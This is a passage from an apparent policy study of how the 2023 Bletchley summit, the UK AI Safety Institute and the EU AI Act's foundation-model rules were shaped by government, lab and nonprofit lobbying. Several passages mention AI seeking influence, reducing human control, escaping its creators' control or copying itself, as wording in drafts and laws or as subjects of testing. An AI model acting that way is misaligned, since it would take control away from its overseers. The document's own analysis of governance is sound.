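The white paper continued an approach that Conservative governments had called "pro-innovation" since 2021. As Ritchie and colleagues describe it, existing regulators would deal with particular uses of AI, and nobody would regulate the underlying technology. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that leaving the EU had freed Britain to become an "AI superpower". Boris Johnson had raised extreme risks in public as prime minister, asking the UN General Assembly in 2019 whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race", but little came of it, and his government went on to promise light regulation.

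Downing Street had apparently heard warnings from inside the industry before the white paper came out. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman report based on dozens of interviews, traces some of them to Henry de Zoete, an adviser who had once worked with Altman in Silicon Valley. When de Zoete arrived in Downing Street in 2022, he told the head of the civil service that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. He arranged for the British government to get the same briefing. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Hinton told a Cabinet Office minister that a superintelligent AI might be dangerously good at persuading people. In early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing AI imitation of his own voice.

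Most of Dunn's sources were anonymous and recalling events from about three years earlier, so the exact dates may be wrong. If the dates are roughly right, the labs were warning Downing Street in private before either open letter appeared. The warnings had not changed the government's written policy by the end of March, though officials may have finished most of the white paper before hearing them.

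The government's description of its new £100 million taskforce changed faster. In April the aims were mainly about growth, although the government also wanted Britain to be "a global standard bearer for AI safety". In June it appointed Ian Hogarth as chair, and its press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, put "vital AI safety research" first. Hogarth then asked AI specialists and safety researchers on Twitter to get in touch, writing that "we have £100m to spend on AI safety". By September the taskforce had the same budget but a mostly different purpose, and the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, using a newly popular term for the most capable models.

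### Two accounts of the 24 May meeting

Between the taskforce's launch and Hogarth's appointment, Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. They issued a joint statement that day, which the UK government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Later accounts in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) and by Ritchie and colleagues differ on who proposed a summit.

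| | Joint statement, May 2023 | TIME, January 2025 | Ritchie and colleagues, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreed by Sunak and the three chiefs | Includes two people with knowledge of the meeting | Politico's reporting from 2024 |
| Extreme risks | The two sides discussed risks up to "existential threats" | Sunak raised the risks, to the chiefs' surprise | The two sides discussed how severe existential risk was |
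| Summit | Not mentioned | Sunak invited the chiefs to a summit his government was already planning | The chiefs argued that Britain could lead one |
| Access to models | Not mentioned, though the chiefs agreed to work with the taskforce | Sunak got each chief to promise access before release | Not mentioned |

According to TIME, the government had the idea for the summit and then invited the labs, but Ritchie and colleagues' account suggests that the labs may have given Sunak the idea, or at least persuaded him to hold it. In neither account did a safety nonprofit propose the summit.

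Ritchie and colleagues credit the chiefs, even though they wrote for GovAI, a safety nonprofit. But they take this claim from Politico, so their paper isn't independent evidence of what happened in the room.

According to TIME, Sunak asked the chiefs why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. This sounds like the extinction statement, but that came out six days after the meeting. The chiefs may have signed it already, and someone may have told Sunak. If so, a nonprofit's text reached the prime minister before the public saw it, which would be a real sign of influence. Or TIME's sources may have confused the meeting with the events of the following week, in which case they could easily have misremembered the invitation to the summit too.

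TIME's description of the summit also seems to partly reflect hindsight. It says Britain was planning in May for an event "that November", but the Financial Times headline on the June announcement said only "autumn". If officials had not settled on a month by June, they may have had little more than an intention to hold a summit in May.

The joint statement does not mention a summit, which fits either account, because Sunak had not yet secured American support. He sought Biden's backing on a visit to Washington in June, according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). The statement does record Sunak telling the chiefs that Britain was "well placed to lead the international discussion". So he already wanted a leading role by the day of the meeting, whoever first suggested a summit. Most likely he arrived with that ambition, and perhaps a vague plan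 for an event, and the chiefs encouraged him.

The idea of a summit was itself not very original. In 2018 the Lords committee had suggested holding one in London, and a government that wants international influence but has little market power will often think of hosting a conference.

Both accounts date the idea for the summit to before the extinction statement was published. Sanchez Graells (2023), writing on 7 June, thought that claims about an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. The statement may well have made the summit easier to announce, but it can't have been the source of the idea unless Sunak had heard about the statement privately beforehand.

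### Sunak's motives and the labs' interest

Sunak was the "driving force" behind the summit, according to *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter about his later work for Anthropic. The letter came from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vets the jobs that former ministers take.

Sunak had several motives for hosting the summit that did not depend on anyone persuading him about catastrophic risk. When he took office in October 2022, Britain had weak productivity growth and high inflation, and he looked to technology for growth. A summit also offered Britain a role after Brexit. Britain's AI industry attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, less than a third of China's total and less than a tenth of America's, so the country could not hope to lead by size. According to The National (2023), Sunak nevertheless told his cabinet in October 2023 that Britain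 was "uniquely placed" to lead the discussions because it was the world's third most advanced country in AI.

Think tanks outside the safety movement encouraged the same ambition. The Tony Blair Institute called for British leadership in AI and wanted ten times the planned increase in national computing capacity. It also welcomed steps the government had already announced, so its report can't have prompted those.

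Sunak may also have been thinking of his legacy. Polls in late 2023 suggested that his government was in its last session of Parliament, and by 2026 PoliticsHome wrote that his early work on AI had left him with "something of a legacy". But that judgment was made in hindsight, so it is weak evidence of his motives in 2023, and prime ministers who expect to stay in office also like hosting summits.

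Matt Clifford, the technology investor whom Sunak appointed as one of his two representatives for the summit, gave another reason when he appeared before MPs a week after the event, in a session published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He told them that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, that companies would release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment, and that nobody could predict what those models would be able to do. He described the summer of 2023 as "the calm before the storm", which is why the government wanted to hold the summit quickly. Safety researchers had been making a similar argument, though the labs used the same one as Clifford.

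Growth, Brexit and legacy explain why Sunak would host a summit on AI better than they explain why it would be about safety. He could have hosted one about investment, or about ethics, as the Lords committee had wanted. But safety was also the topic most open to a new host. Clifford pointed out that the G7, the UN, the OECD and the G20 were all discussing AI already, and that none of them had put safety at the center. If Sunak wanted to be first at something, he might have chosen safety for that reason alone, provided credible people told him the danger was real, which the lab chiefs and Hinton had done.

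The labs also had something to gain. They may have wanted a government that took their technology seriously without restricting it, and Sunak offered them attention and a testing arrangement while promising not to "rush to regulate". The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had recommended a narrow AI bill, but the government left it out of the King's Speech in November.

However, the companies disagreed about the focus on safety. According to Dunn, a former official remembers Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complaining that it was "putting people off AI". So the suspicion that large technology companies steered the summit toward long-term risks is plausible for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but apparently wrong for Meta.

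### Nonprofits in the taskforce and at the summit

Hogarth shared many of the safety nonprofits' concerns, though he was not a member of any of them. He had signed the pause letter and published an essay in the Financial Times arguing that people were "not powerless to slow down this race" toward very powerful AI. Sunak's decision to appoint him is good evidence that the government had changed its priorities by June. It is less clear whether the nonprofits influenced that decision.

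The nonprofits were more clearly useful once the taskforce started work. The British government had almost no one who could test an advanced model for dangerous abilities. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant responsible for AI policy, told MPs that officials had relied on outside expertise from "quite a small set of organisations", some of which were small. The taskforce's first progress report, in September, named two nonprofits, ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety, among its technical partners. Few other groups in the world had tried testing models for dangerous abilities at the time.

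Mian said the taskforce had hired from universities and industry, and TIME reported that the later institute had attracted well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who became the institute's chief technology officer, had worked at GovAI and then at OpenAI, so both may have contributed to her expertise.

Career officials and political advisers also did a lot of the work. The UK government's official biography *Henry De Zoete* credits him with leading both the summit and the creation of the institute. UKTN (2024) reported that when the civil servant Nitarshan Rajkumar left government in 2024, Hogarth said Rajkumar had done "an extraordinary amount" to make the institute happen, and Clifford praised him similarly. Farewell messages tend to be generous, but this praise suggests that Rajkumar made a real contribution.

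GovAI's memos and seconded staff gave nonprofits another way to influence the summit. GovAI itself is the main source for how extensive this advice was, but secondments are easy to check and hard to invent. Seconded staff could have influenced briefings, the agenda and the choice of experts without leaving any public trace. Such advice is the most plausible way that nonprofits influenced the summit's content, but it is also the least well documented.

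Attendance at Bletchley is much weaker evidence of influence. British officials aimed to settle the declaration's wording by 25 October, a week before the guests arrived, so people who only came to the summit could hardly have changed it. The guests also came from more than one side. GovAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Future of Life Institute attended, as did the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which concentrate more on AI's present effects on society.

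Many other groups complained of being shut out. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, noted criticism of the "narrow cast list" and "doom-laden" focus. Mian thought the press had "massively oversold" the split between groups worried about present harms and those worried about existential risk. At one roundtable, the taskforce showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class, but most of the agenda was not about bias.

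Even the nonprofits closest to the government did not get everything they wanted. Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had wanted more from the summit than voluntary promises. On the second day, nine companies made a voluntary agreement to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. Seven of them had made the July White House commitments, and the other two were the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's X. Clifford called the agreement a landmark but admitted that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

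### From draft to declaration

Clifford led the negotiations, according to a later TIME profile. He joined the technology ministry about ten weeks before he spoke to MPs, so he did most of this work in September and October.

Bloomberg obtained a leaked draft of the declaration dated 16 October, and Fortune published its report as *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). The final text keeps much of the draft's structure, with some revealing changes in wording.

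| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Source of that harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | AI that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
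| Importance of misuse and loss of control | "the most significant of these risks" | "substantial risks" that "may arise" |
| Systems whose developers have special responsibility | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |
| Ways of measuring safety | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

The British drafters managed to keep the word "catastrophic", but they had to drop "dangerous" in several places, as well as the idea that an AI system might seek influence for itself.

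That idea is the most distinctive thing in the draft. Few diplomats would have come up with it, but safety researchers had written about power-seeking AI for years. GovAI's survey that spring gave it as an example of a dangerous capability. This suggests fairly strongly that someone familiar with the safety literature contributed to the British text. That person could have worked for a nonprofit, a lab or the taskforce, since all three used the same vocabulary by then.

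The final version still refers to "alignment with human intent", another idea from the same literature. The other governments were therefore willing to sign a statement about AI that does not do what people want, but at least one of them probably objected to describing AI as pursuing power. They may have found the phrase alarming, or just scientifically doubtful.

The declaration also covers many concerns that safety nonprofits did not focus on. It calls human rights, fairness, bias and privacy "critically important", a passage that Fortune (2023) read as acknowledging AI's immediate effects. Bloomberg published only extracts from the October draft, so it is hard to tell whether the British included this passage from the start or added it later for others.

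### What other governments wanted

Clifford refused to tell MPs what individual countries had asked for, so any account of their demands is partly guesswork. He did name three subjects that remained difficult. Governments disagreed about whether companies should release powerful models for anyone to download, whether bias and unequal economic effects count as safety issues, and what poorer countries should do if a handful of companies elsewhere control the technology. The declaration does not address the release of models, takes a broad view of what counts as a safety issue, and promises to help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

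British officials spoke to the White House and the US Commerce Department weekly before the summit, and daily as it approached. In public the Americans put more weight on concrete problems such as bias and job losses, while Sunak warned that humanity could "lose control of AI completely", as ITPro Today noted. The documents differed less, since Biden's order also covers models that might evade human control. The White House had therefore accepted language fairly close to the phrase that disappeared from the British draft, so there is no obvious reason to suspect it of removing that phrase.

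The United States was less willing to accept British leadership. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo used the summit to announce an American safety institute, and Harris gave a speech on US policy away from the venue to get more press attention. Bloomberg quoted Anand Menon, a political scientist, as calling the timing "insensitive". A British official replied that the Americans had told London about their institute months earlier and that the announcement was planned to coincide with the summit.

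According to Milligan and Deutsch, the European Commission pushed for international cooperation on frontier AI safety. It also wanted the declaration to agree with the EU's AI law and to cover cyberattacks and the loss of control over advanced systems. The UK government's final text allows countries to classify risks according to their own "applicable legal frameworks", which would have suited the Commission. The text also recommends a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, which is the language of the British white paper.

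Some Conservative MPs opposed inviting China to the summit, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean much less. Clifford told MPs that there were well-known differences with China on many subjects and that the declaration had to stay "relatively high-level". China seems to have influenced the declaration mainly by making it vaguer, though Clifford did not mention any particular Chinese demand.

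China signed the declaration and agreed to an international scientific report on AI, which Bengio would chair. The organisers left it out of the talks on the most sensitive subject, testing models, which included only the G7 and similar countries. Clifford denied that this reflected a dispute. He said Western labs did not serve customers in China and Chinese labs did not serve customers outside it, so neither group of governments had much use for the other's testing agreement.

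### The AI Safety Institute

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute a few days before the summit, in a speech at the Royal Society. The government created it by making the taskforce permanent, so the decision was less new than it looked. Mian told MPs that the institute was needed because companies had a commercial incentive to rush testing, they should not be "marking their own homework", and the science of testing was so young that it needed public money. The government promised to maintain the taskforce's level of funding until the end of the decade.

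Officials had been working on access to models since the May meeting. On 12 June Sunak announced that the three labs would give Britain "early or priority access", but according to TIME nobody had decided what this meant. The government then asked for full access to the models' weights. The labs refused, partly because other governments would have asked for the same. Officials privately admitted that the request had been a mistake. They settled for testing models through the labs' own systems, with a promise that the labs would not keep logs of the tests.

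This episode is the best evidence of how much power the labs had over British policy. The labs decided how far the government's institute could look into their models, and officials concluded that they needed to stay on good terms with the companies. The labs could not have stopped the government from setting up the institute, and there is no sign that they wanted to.

The nonprofits' influence is easier to see in what the institute tested. Its staff checked whether models could help with biological or cyber attacks and whether they could escape their creators' control. A government interested only in security would probably have tested for help with attacks anyway. It would have been much less likely to test for escape without the work of groups such as ARC Evals, although the leading labs were also interested in that question.

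### Sunak's post at Anthropic

In 2025 Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic and also took an advisory job at Microsoft. Some readers may see the Anthropic post as a sign that he had favored the labs while in office, a possibility ACOBA considered before he started.

ACOBA found that Sunak had met Anthropic once, at the May 2023 roundtable, apart from any contact at large events such as the summit. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. ACOBA therefore concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward, but noted that some of his policies might have benefited companies like Anthropic. It barred him from lobbying the British government for the company until two years after he left office. Sunak said Anthropic had approached him only after he stepped down as leader of the opposition, and that he would give the money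 to a charity he had founded with his wife.

The appointment is very weak evidence of why Sunak held the summit. A former prime minister with a Stanford MBA and an enthusiasm for technology would probably have received offers like this whether or not he had hoped for them in 2023.

ACOBA's account of Sunak's dealings with Anthropic is incomplete. The Cabinet Office told ACOBA that Anthropic's agreements with the government came after Sunak left office, and the ones it cited date from 2025. But in May 2023, if TIME is right, Amodei promised Sunak early access to Anthropic's models. That November, Clifford told MPs that officials were negotiating detailed terms with all three labs. The promise placed an obligation on Anthropic and gave it no obvious favor, so it hardly suggests a reward. It does mean the one meeting ACOBA counted was more consequential than ACOBA implied in its letter.

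## The foundation-model rules in the EU AI Act

The Future of Life Institute asked the European Union for rules on foundation models in 2021. By May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the French government had put some into a draft of the AI Act. Public alarm about ChatGPT can't explain either step, so the nonprofits' influence is easier to isolate here than in the other three cases. The nonprofits could only have influenced the law's content, because the Commission had already proposed the Act by then.

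The Commission proposes an EU law, Parliament and the Council each adopt a position on it, and negotiators from all three settle the final version in closed meetings called trilogues. A different member state chairs the Council every six months and writes its drafts. Until 2023 officials mostly used the term "general-purpose AI systems", which covers much the same products as "foundation models".

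| Text | Duties on developers of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None, unless the system had a high-risk purpose |
| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | None, with an explicit exemption |
| French draft, May 2022 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and risk management, which developers would check themselves |
| Council position, December 2022 | Some of the high-risk requirements, with the details left to the Commission |
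| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Assess foreseeable risks; for generative models, also disclose that content is AI-generated and summarise copyrighted training data |
| Final deal, December 2023 | Documentation and copyright duties for most models; testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security for the largest |

### From an exemption to a draft rule

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by what people used them for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as education and law enforcement. A model that could do many things had no obvious place in this scheme. Schyns (2023) used freedom of information requests to obtain minutes of the Council's meetings for *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. According to the minutes, the Commission at first saw no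 need even to define general-purpose AI, "as only high-risk use is regulated".

The Future of Life Institute disagreed from the start. It hired two people to work on EU policy in 2021, and its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) is dated 4 August, less than four months after the proposal. In the paper, the institute asked lawmakers to consider future risks as well as present ones. The paper's examples included GPT-3, an OpenAI model that tended to write about violence when a prompt mentioned Muslims.

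The institute may have helped to bring general-purpose AI systems to the Council's attention, but the Council's first draft exempted the release of such systems. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) describes a new article under which releasing a general-purpose system would not "trigger any of the requirements" of the law. Only those who used the system for a high-risk purpose would have duties.

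The exemption had several critics. *Ada Lovelace publishes expert opinion on regulating AI in Europe* (Open Future, 2022) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a legal opinion by Lilian Edwards in March 2022 that objected to it. *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) describes broad agreement among speakers at Parliament's 21 March hearing on the Act that general-purpose systems should not be exempt. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, asked that these systems meet Article 15, which sets the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems. Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, a Dutch group that promotes responsible AI, compared the developers to chemical companies, which are liable for their products even though they don't know every use. Andrea Renda, of a think tank partly funded by large technology companies, agreed with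 Muller. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, said it should have "as few exclusions as possible".

France took over the Council's presidency in January 2022 and replaced the exemption with duties that May. Its draft required developers to meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain a system for managing risks. The *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) carried the headline "France backs major FLI position".

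Some evidence supports this implied claim of credit. On the EA Forum that January, Brakel and Uuk, the institute's two EU staff, had listed France among the governments they had engaged with. The French draft then included all three requirements that Tegmark had asked for in March. The contact and the request both came before the draft, so the hypothesis that the institute influenced France passes a hoop test.

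The match with Article 15 is only moderately strong evidence, though. A developer can make a model accurate and secure without knowing what customers will do with it, so French officials looking for requirements that suited general-purpose systems might well have picked the same article. They also had comments from many other member states on the Slovenian draft.

France did not adopt everything the Future of Life Institute wanted. The institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), dated the same month as the French draft, proposes full legal articles. These would have required developers to assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems in an EU database, and keep looking for new risks. They would also have required an outside body to check each system before release, whereas the French draft had developers check their own systems.

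In that paper, the institute argued that an exemption would leave small European companies responsible for American models they could not inspect, and it warned about bias, extremist content and leaks of personal data. It did not mention human extinction, although Brakel and Uuk had told the EA Forum that reducing existential risk was a priority for their work in Europe. They had evidently chosen arguments that more legislators would accept. The argument about small companies came from ALLAI, which the paper credits. This makes it harder to separate the institute's influence from that of groups with quite different concerns, because they all asked for the same thing and gave the same reasons.

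### The companies' campaign in 2022

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. On this view, a general-purpose model is not dangerous in itself and its developer can't foresee every use, so the company that applies it to hiring or medicine should carry the duties. Google told the Commission in July 2022 that developers would find some of the proposed requirements "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which had taken over as chair of the Council, that the Act did not need a section on general-purpose AI.

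OpenAI's lobbying on the Act became public in 2023, when *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo 2023) reported in TIME that three of the company's staff had met Commission officials in June 2022 and that it had sent a seven-page white paper that September. In the white paper, OpenAI argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" and described the safeguards it already used. A Commission source recalled that in the June meeting OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

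The companies also had allies. In September the US government warned the Czechs in an unofficial paper that the duties would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible. BSA, a software lobby that Microsoft founded in 1988, organised a letter against the rules and asked small European firms to sign it. The European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign, because an exemption for developers would leave compliance to firms like theirs.

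In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, the Council adopted a compromise that governments had almost entirely negotiated before the release. General-purpose systems would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements, but the Commission would first study which ones and then write the details, at least a year and a half later.

People disagreed about who had won. In November 2022, Politico profiled the Future of Life Institute's Brussels office, by then a team of three. According to NEWS.am's summary, Politico found that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments with the institute, and that most people thought the institute effective. Three months later, Schyns described the postponement as a victory for the companies. Both views are defensible, because the companies had gained a great deal compared with the French draft but had lost the complete exemption they had in Slovenia's.

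### Parliament after ChatGPT

Members of Parliament had been arguing about general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022. The Greens and the Left wanted to treat any system without a defined use as high-risk. The liberal Renew group wanted developers to meet only the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The center-right European People's Party wanted a little more, and the conservative ECR group wanted no duties. The negotiators set the subject aside. In February 2023 Schyns thought that Parliament might postpone it, as the Council had, and that strict obligations were "highly unlikely" to come out of the final talks.

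In March, Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who jointly led work on the Act, proposed classifying systems like ChatGPT as high-risk if they wrote complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German member of the European People's Party, objected that this would make many harmless activities high-risk. Schyns had recorded an early step toward the idea in February, before the pause letter of late March, so the letter can't have started it and ChatGPT very probably did.

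Researchers who study AI's present harms pushed in the same direction. The AI Now Institute and colleagues at other organisations argued in a brief with more than 50 signatories that general-purpose AI carried serious risks and that the Act must not exempt it. Amba Kak, one of its lead researchers, wanted the law to treat such models as high-risk, according to the Mozilla Foundation. These researchers were not part of the safety movement, and several of them thought talk of extinction distracted from real problems.

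Parliament adopted its position on 14 June. It dropped the high-risk label for general-purpose AI but created a separate category for foundation models. A new Article 28b would require their developers to show that they had dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of generative models would also have to make clear that a machine had produced the content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

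OpenAI had wanted to avoid the high-risk label, and a spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported the new category. OpenAI had also objected to an amendment that would have covered systems whose output could pass for human work, and that amendment was removed. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups. But Google and Microsoft had also opposed the high-risk label, as had Voss and others on the right, so Parliament might have dropped the label even without OpenAI's white paper. The objection to crediting the Future of Life Institute with the French draft applies equally here.

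### Meetings and money

Companies had far more contact with lawmakers than nonprofits did. By mid-January 2023, members of Parliament had recorded 1,012 meetings about AI. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of these, and civil society groups for about 13%. Google had 28 meetings, Microsoft 14 and Meta 10. Among the critics, the consumer organisation BEUC had 18 and European Digital Rights had 11. The Future of Life Institute was not in the top ten, so it had at most nine meetings.

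The imbalance grew in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023).

| Meetings on AI in 2023, up to autumn | Total | With companies and trade associations | With civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Parliament | 277 | 185 | About one in ten |
| Commissioners and other senior Commission officials | 97 | 84 | 12 |

Google had ten of the meetings with senior Commission officials, nearly as many as all civil society groups combined. The technology industry's declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023, but these figures cover lobbying on all EU laws, and nobody had to declare how much they spent on the AI Act.

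The registers miss a lot of lobbying. Most members of Parliament reported meetings voluntarily, and neither their assistants nor diplomats in the Council had to report any. One assistant told Schyns that good lobbyists prefer to meet assistants, because assistants do the drafting. The Future of Life Institute held a workshop for parliamentary assistants just before the French draft came out. These figures probably leave out events like that, as well as most of the companies' contact with national governments.

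Meetings are also poor evidence of success, because companies lobby hardest when they are in danger of losing. Parliament's busiest month was March 2023, with 67 meetings, just after its negotiators proposed to regulate systems like ChatGPT. If access decided outcomes, the Act would probably have had no rules for foundation models. But the nonprofits had too few meetings to win by outnumbering anyone, so they needed lawmakers who already had reasons to agree with them.

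### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three governments

The trilogues began in June 2023. Microsoft and Google sent member governments proposed changes to the text, and Meta sent a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions. By October the negotiators were considering stricter duties for a top tier of "very capable foundation models", including outside audits. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, had proposed its own tiered system in September and estimated that about ten companies would fall into the top tier.

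Microsoft adapted quickly. In a paper dated 13 October, four days before the press reported the tiers, it asked that the Act cover "only the most capable category of models". Google wanted the negotiators to reject the top tier.

The most serious opposition came from France, Germany and Italy. In November their representatives resisted any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The three governments then published a joint paper proposing instead that developers follow codes of conduct and publish descriptions of their models, with no penalties at first for breaking the codes.

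France had therefore changed sides since writing the first draft rules in 2022. Mistral, a French start-up that hoped to build a European rival to ChatGPT, had been founded in the spring of 2023. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022. As a minister he had said "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules from America's. In 2023 he helped to organise a letter from 150 companies against Parliament's text, and wrote that its rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that his shares in Mistral earned him an estimated €23 million.

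Mistral had excellent access to policymakers for a company with 22 employees. It met the head of the Commission's digital department about two months after its founding, and President Macron invited it and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the state announce a policy based on it the next.

In Germany, Aleph Alpha met ministers and senior officials, including the chancellor, 12 times between June and November. In its lobbying papers, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications but not models, which became the German government's position. But ministers had their own reasons to want a national AI industry. In April 2023, an internal memo at the economy ministry had recommended making the ministry more visible on AI because the media were covering it so heavily. Public excitement about ChatGPT thus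 strengthened opposition to the rules as well as demand for them.

French policy in 2022 and 2023 also suggests a limit to the Future of Life Institute's influence. If the institute persuaded French officials in 2022, it did so when the rules would have applied almost entirely to American companies, and the officials did not stay persuaded once a French company stood to lose.

### The December deal and the 10^25 threshold

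On 8 December, after a session of about 36 hours, negotiators reached a compromise that includes binding rules for models, which the three governments had tried to prevent. Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of their training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

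Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at a third of their theoretical speed, would perform that many in about five weeks. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can add models below the threshold or change the threshold.

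The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, called the Act's threshold "the most ambitious compute threshold to date". The number fits that description, but Corporate Europe Observatory thought that GPT-4 was the only model above it at the time. The Future Society had expected about ten companies to face the top tier's duties.

Parliament is the most likely reason the binding rules survived. It had voted for them in June 2023, the law could not pass without its consent, and its negotiators had shown they would walk out of talks. Both sides also wanted to finish before the European elections of June 2024. Nonprofits had helped persuade some members of Parliament that developers should have duties, but could not block the law themselves.

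Parliament gave up a lot in exchange. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the deal deleted most of the obligations Parliament had proposed for all foundation models, including checks on fundamental rights. The three governments' codes of conduct also survived as codes of practice, which companies can use to show they comply with the binding rules. Arthur Mensch, who ran Mistral, called the result "perfectly manageable", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said it was "fine".

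The deal suited the safety nonprofits better than the digital-rights groups. It dropped the rights checks for all foundation models but kept risk assessment for the most powerful ones. This may reflect the safety nonprofits' influence, but a simpler explanation is that the strictest duties barely affected Europe's own companies, since neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha had a model above the threshold. France and Germany could accept those duties far more easily than duties on all foundation models.

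The threshold looks even less like a concession to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's 2022 draft articles covered every general-purpose system, regardless of size. By October 2023 Microsoft, not the institute, was asking lawmakers to concentrate on the most capable models, though it also wanted no duties for the rest.

### Comparing requests with the final law

Measuring preference attainment gives a mixed result for both sides.

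| Request | Who made it | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Give developers duties whatever the model's use | Future of Life Institute, ALLAI, AI Now Institute | Yes, though light ones for most models |
| Treat general-purpose AI as high-risk | Greens, the Left, AI Now Institute | No |
| Have an outside body check models before release | Future of Life Institute | No |
| Assess foreseeable misuse | Future of Life Institute | Only for models with systemic risk |
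| Create an EU AI Office | Future of Life Institute | Yes, inside the Commission |
| Regulate uses and not models | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha | No |
| Cover only the most capable models | Microsoft | Partly, since the strictest duties apply only to them |
| Remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft, Meta | No, but a summary is enough |
| Drop reporting on environmental impact | Google, Meta | Mostly, though developers must document energy use |

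The companies had argued since 2021 that the law should not regulate models, and they lost on that principle. The Future of Life Institute wanted models regulated and got that, but it did not get the outside checks that would have given the regulation the most force. Counting the rows each side won would be misleading, because the first row matters much more than most of the others.

Some of the matches are clearly not signs of influence. The institute's 2022 paper defines general-purpose systems by their "generally applicable functions" and gives a list of examples that starts with image and speech recognition. The Slovenian draft of November 2021 has the same phrase and the same examples in the same order. The institute had copied the Council, though comparing its paper only with later Council texts could suggest the reverse.

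The Future of Life Institute asked for an AI Office in July 2023, in *FLI AI Act Trilogues*, but Parliament had already put one in its June text. The same paper recommended treating foundation models and generative AI as kinds of general-purpose AI. The final law does drop the separate category of foundation models, as *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) points out. But the Council had used the term "general-purpose AI" since 2021, so negotiators looking for a compromise could easily have returned to it without advice.

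Claims about the companies' influence need the same caution. Google's complaint of July 2022 and the American paper of September both describe the duties as difficult or impossible to meet. Google may have supplied the argument to US officials, but they could also have arrived at it themselves, because it is an obvious objection to a rule they considered impractical.

Recital 110 of the final law, part of its explanatory introduction, can be traced further because its wording is so unusual. It mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase from the previous month's Bletchley Declaration. It also lists models that copy themselves, as the White House commitments had, and attributes these concerns to "international approaches". Ideas from safety research therefore entered the law at least partly through agreements between governments, which counting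 meetings in Brussels would not detect. Recitals guide how courts and officials read a law but create no duties themselves.

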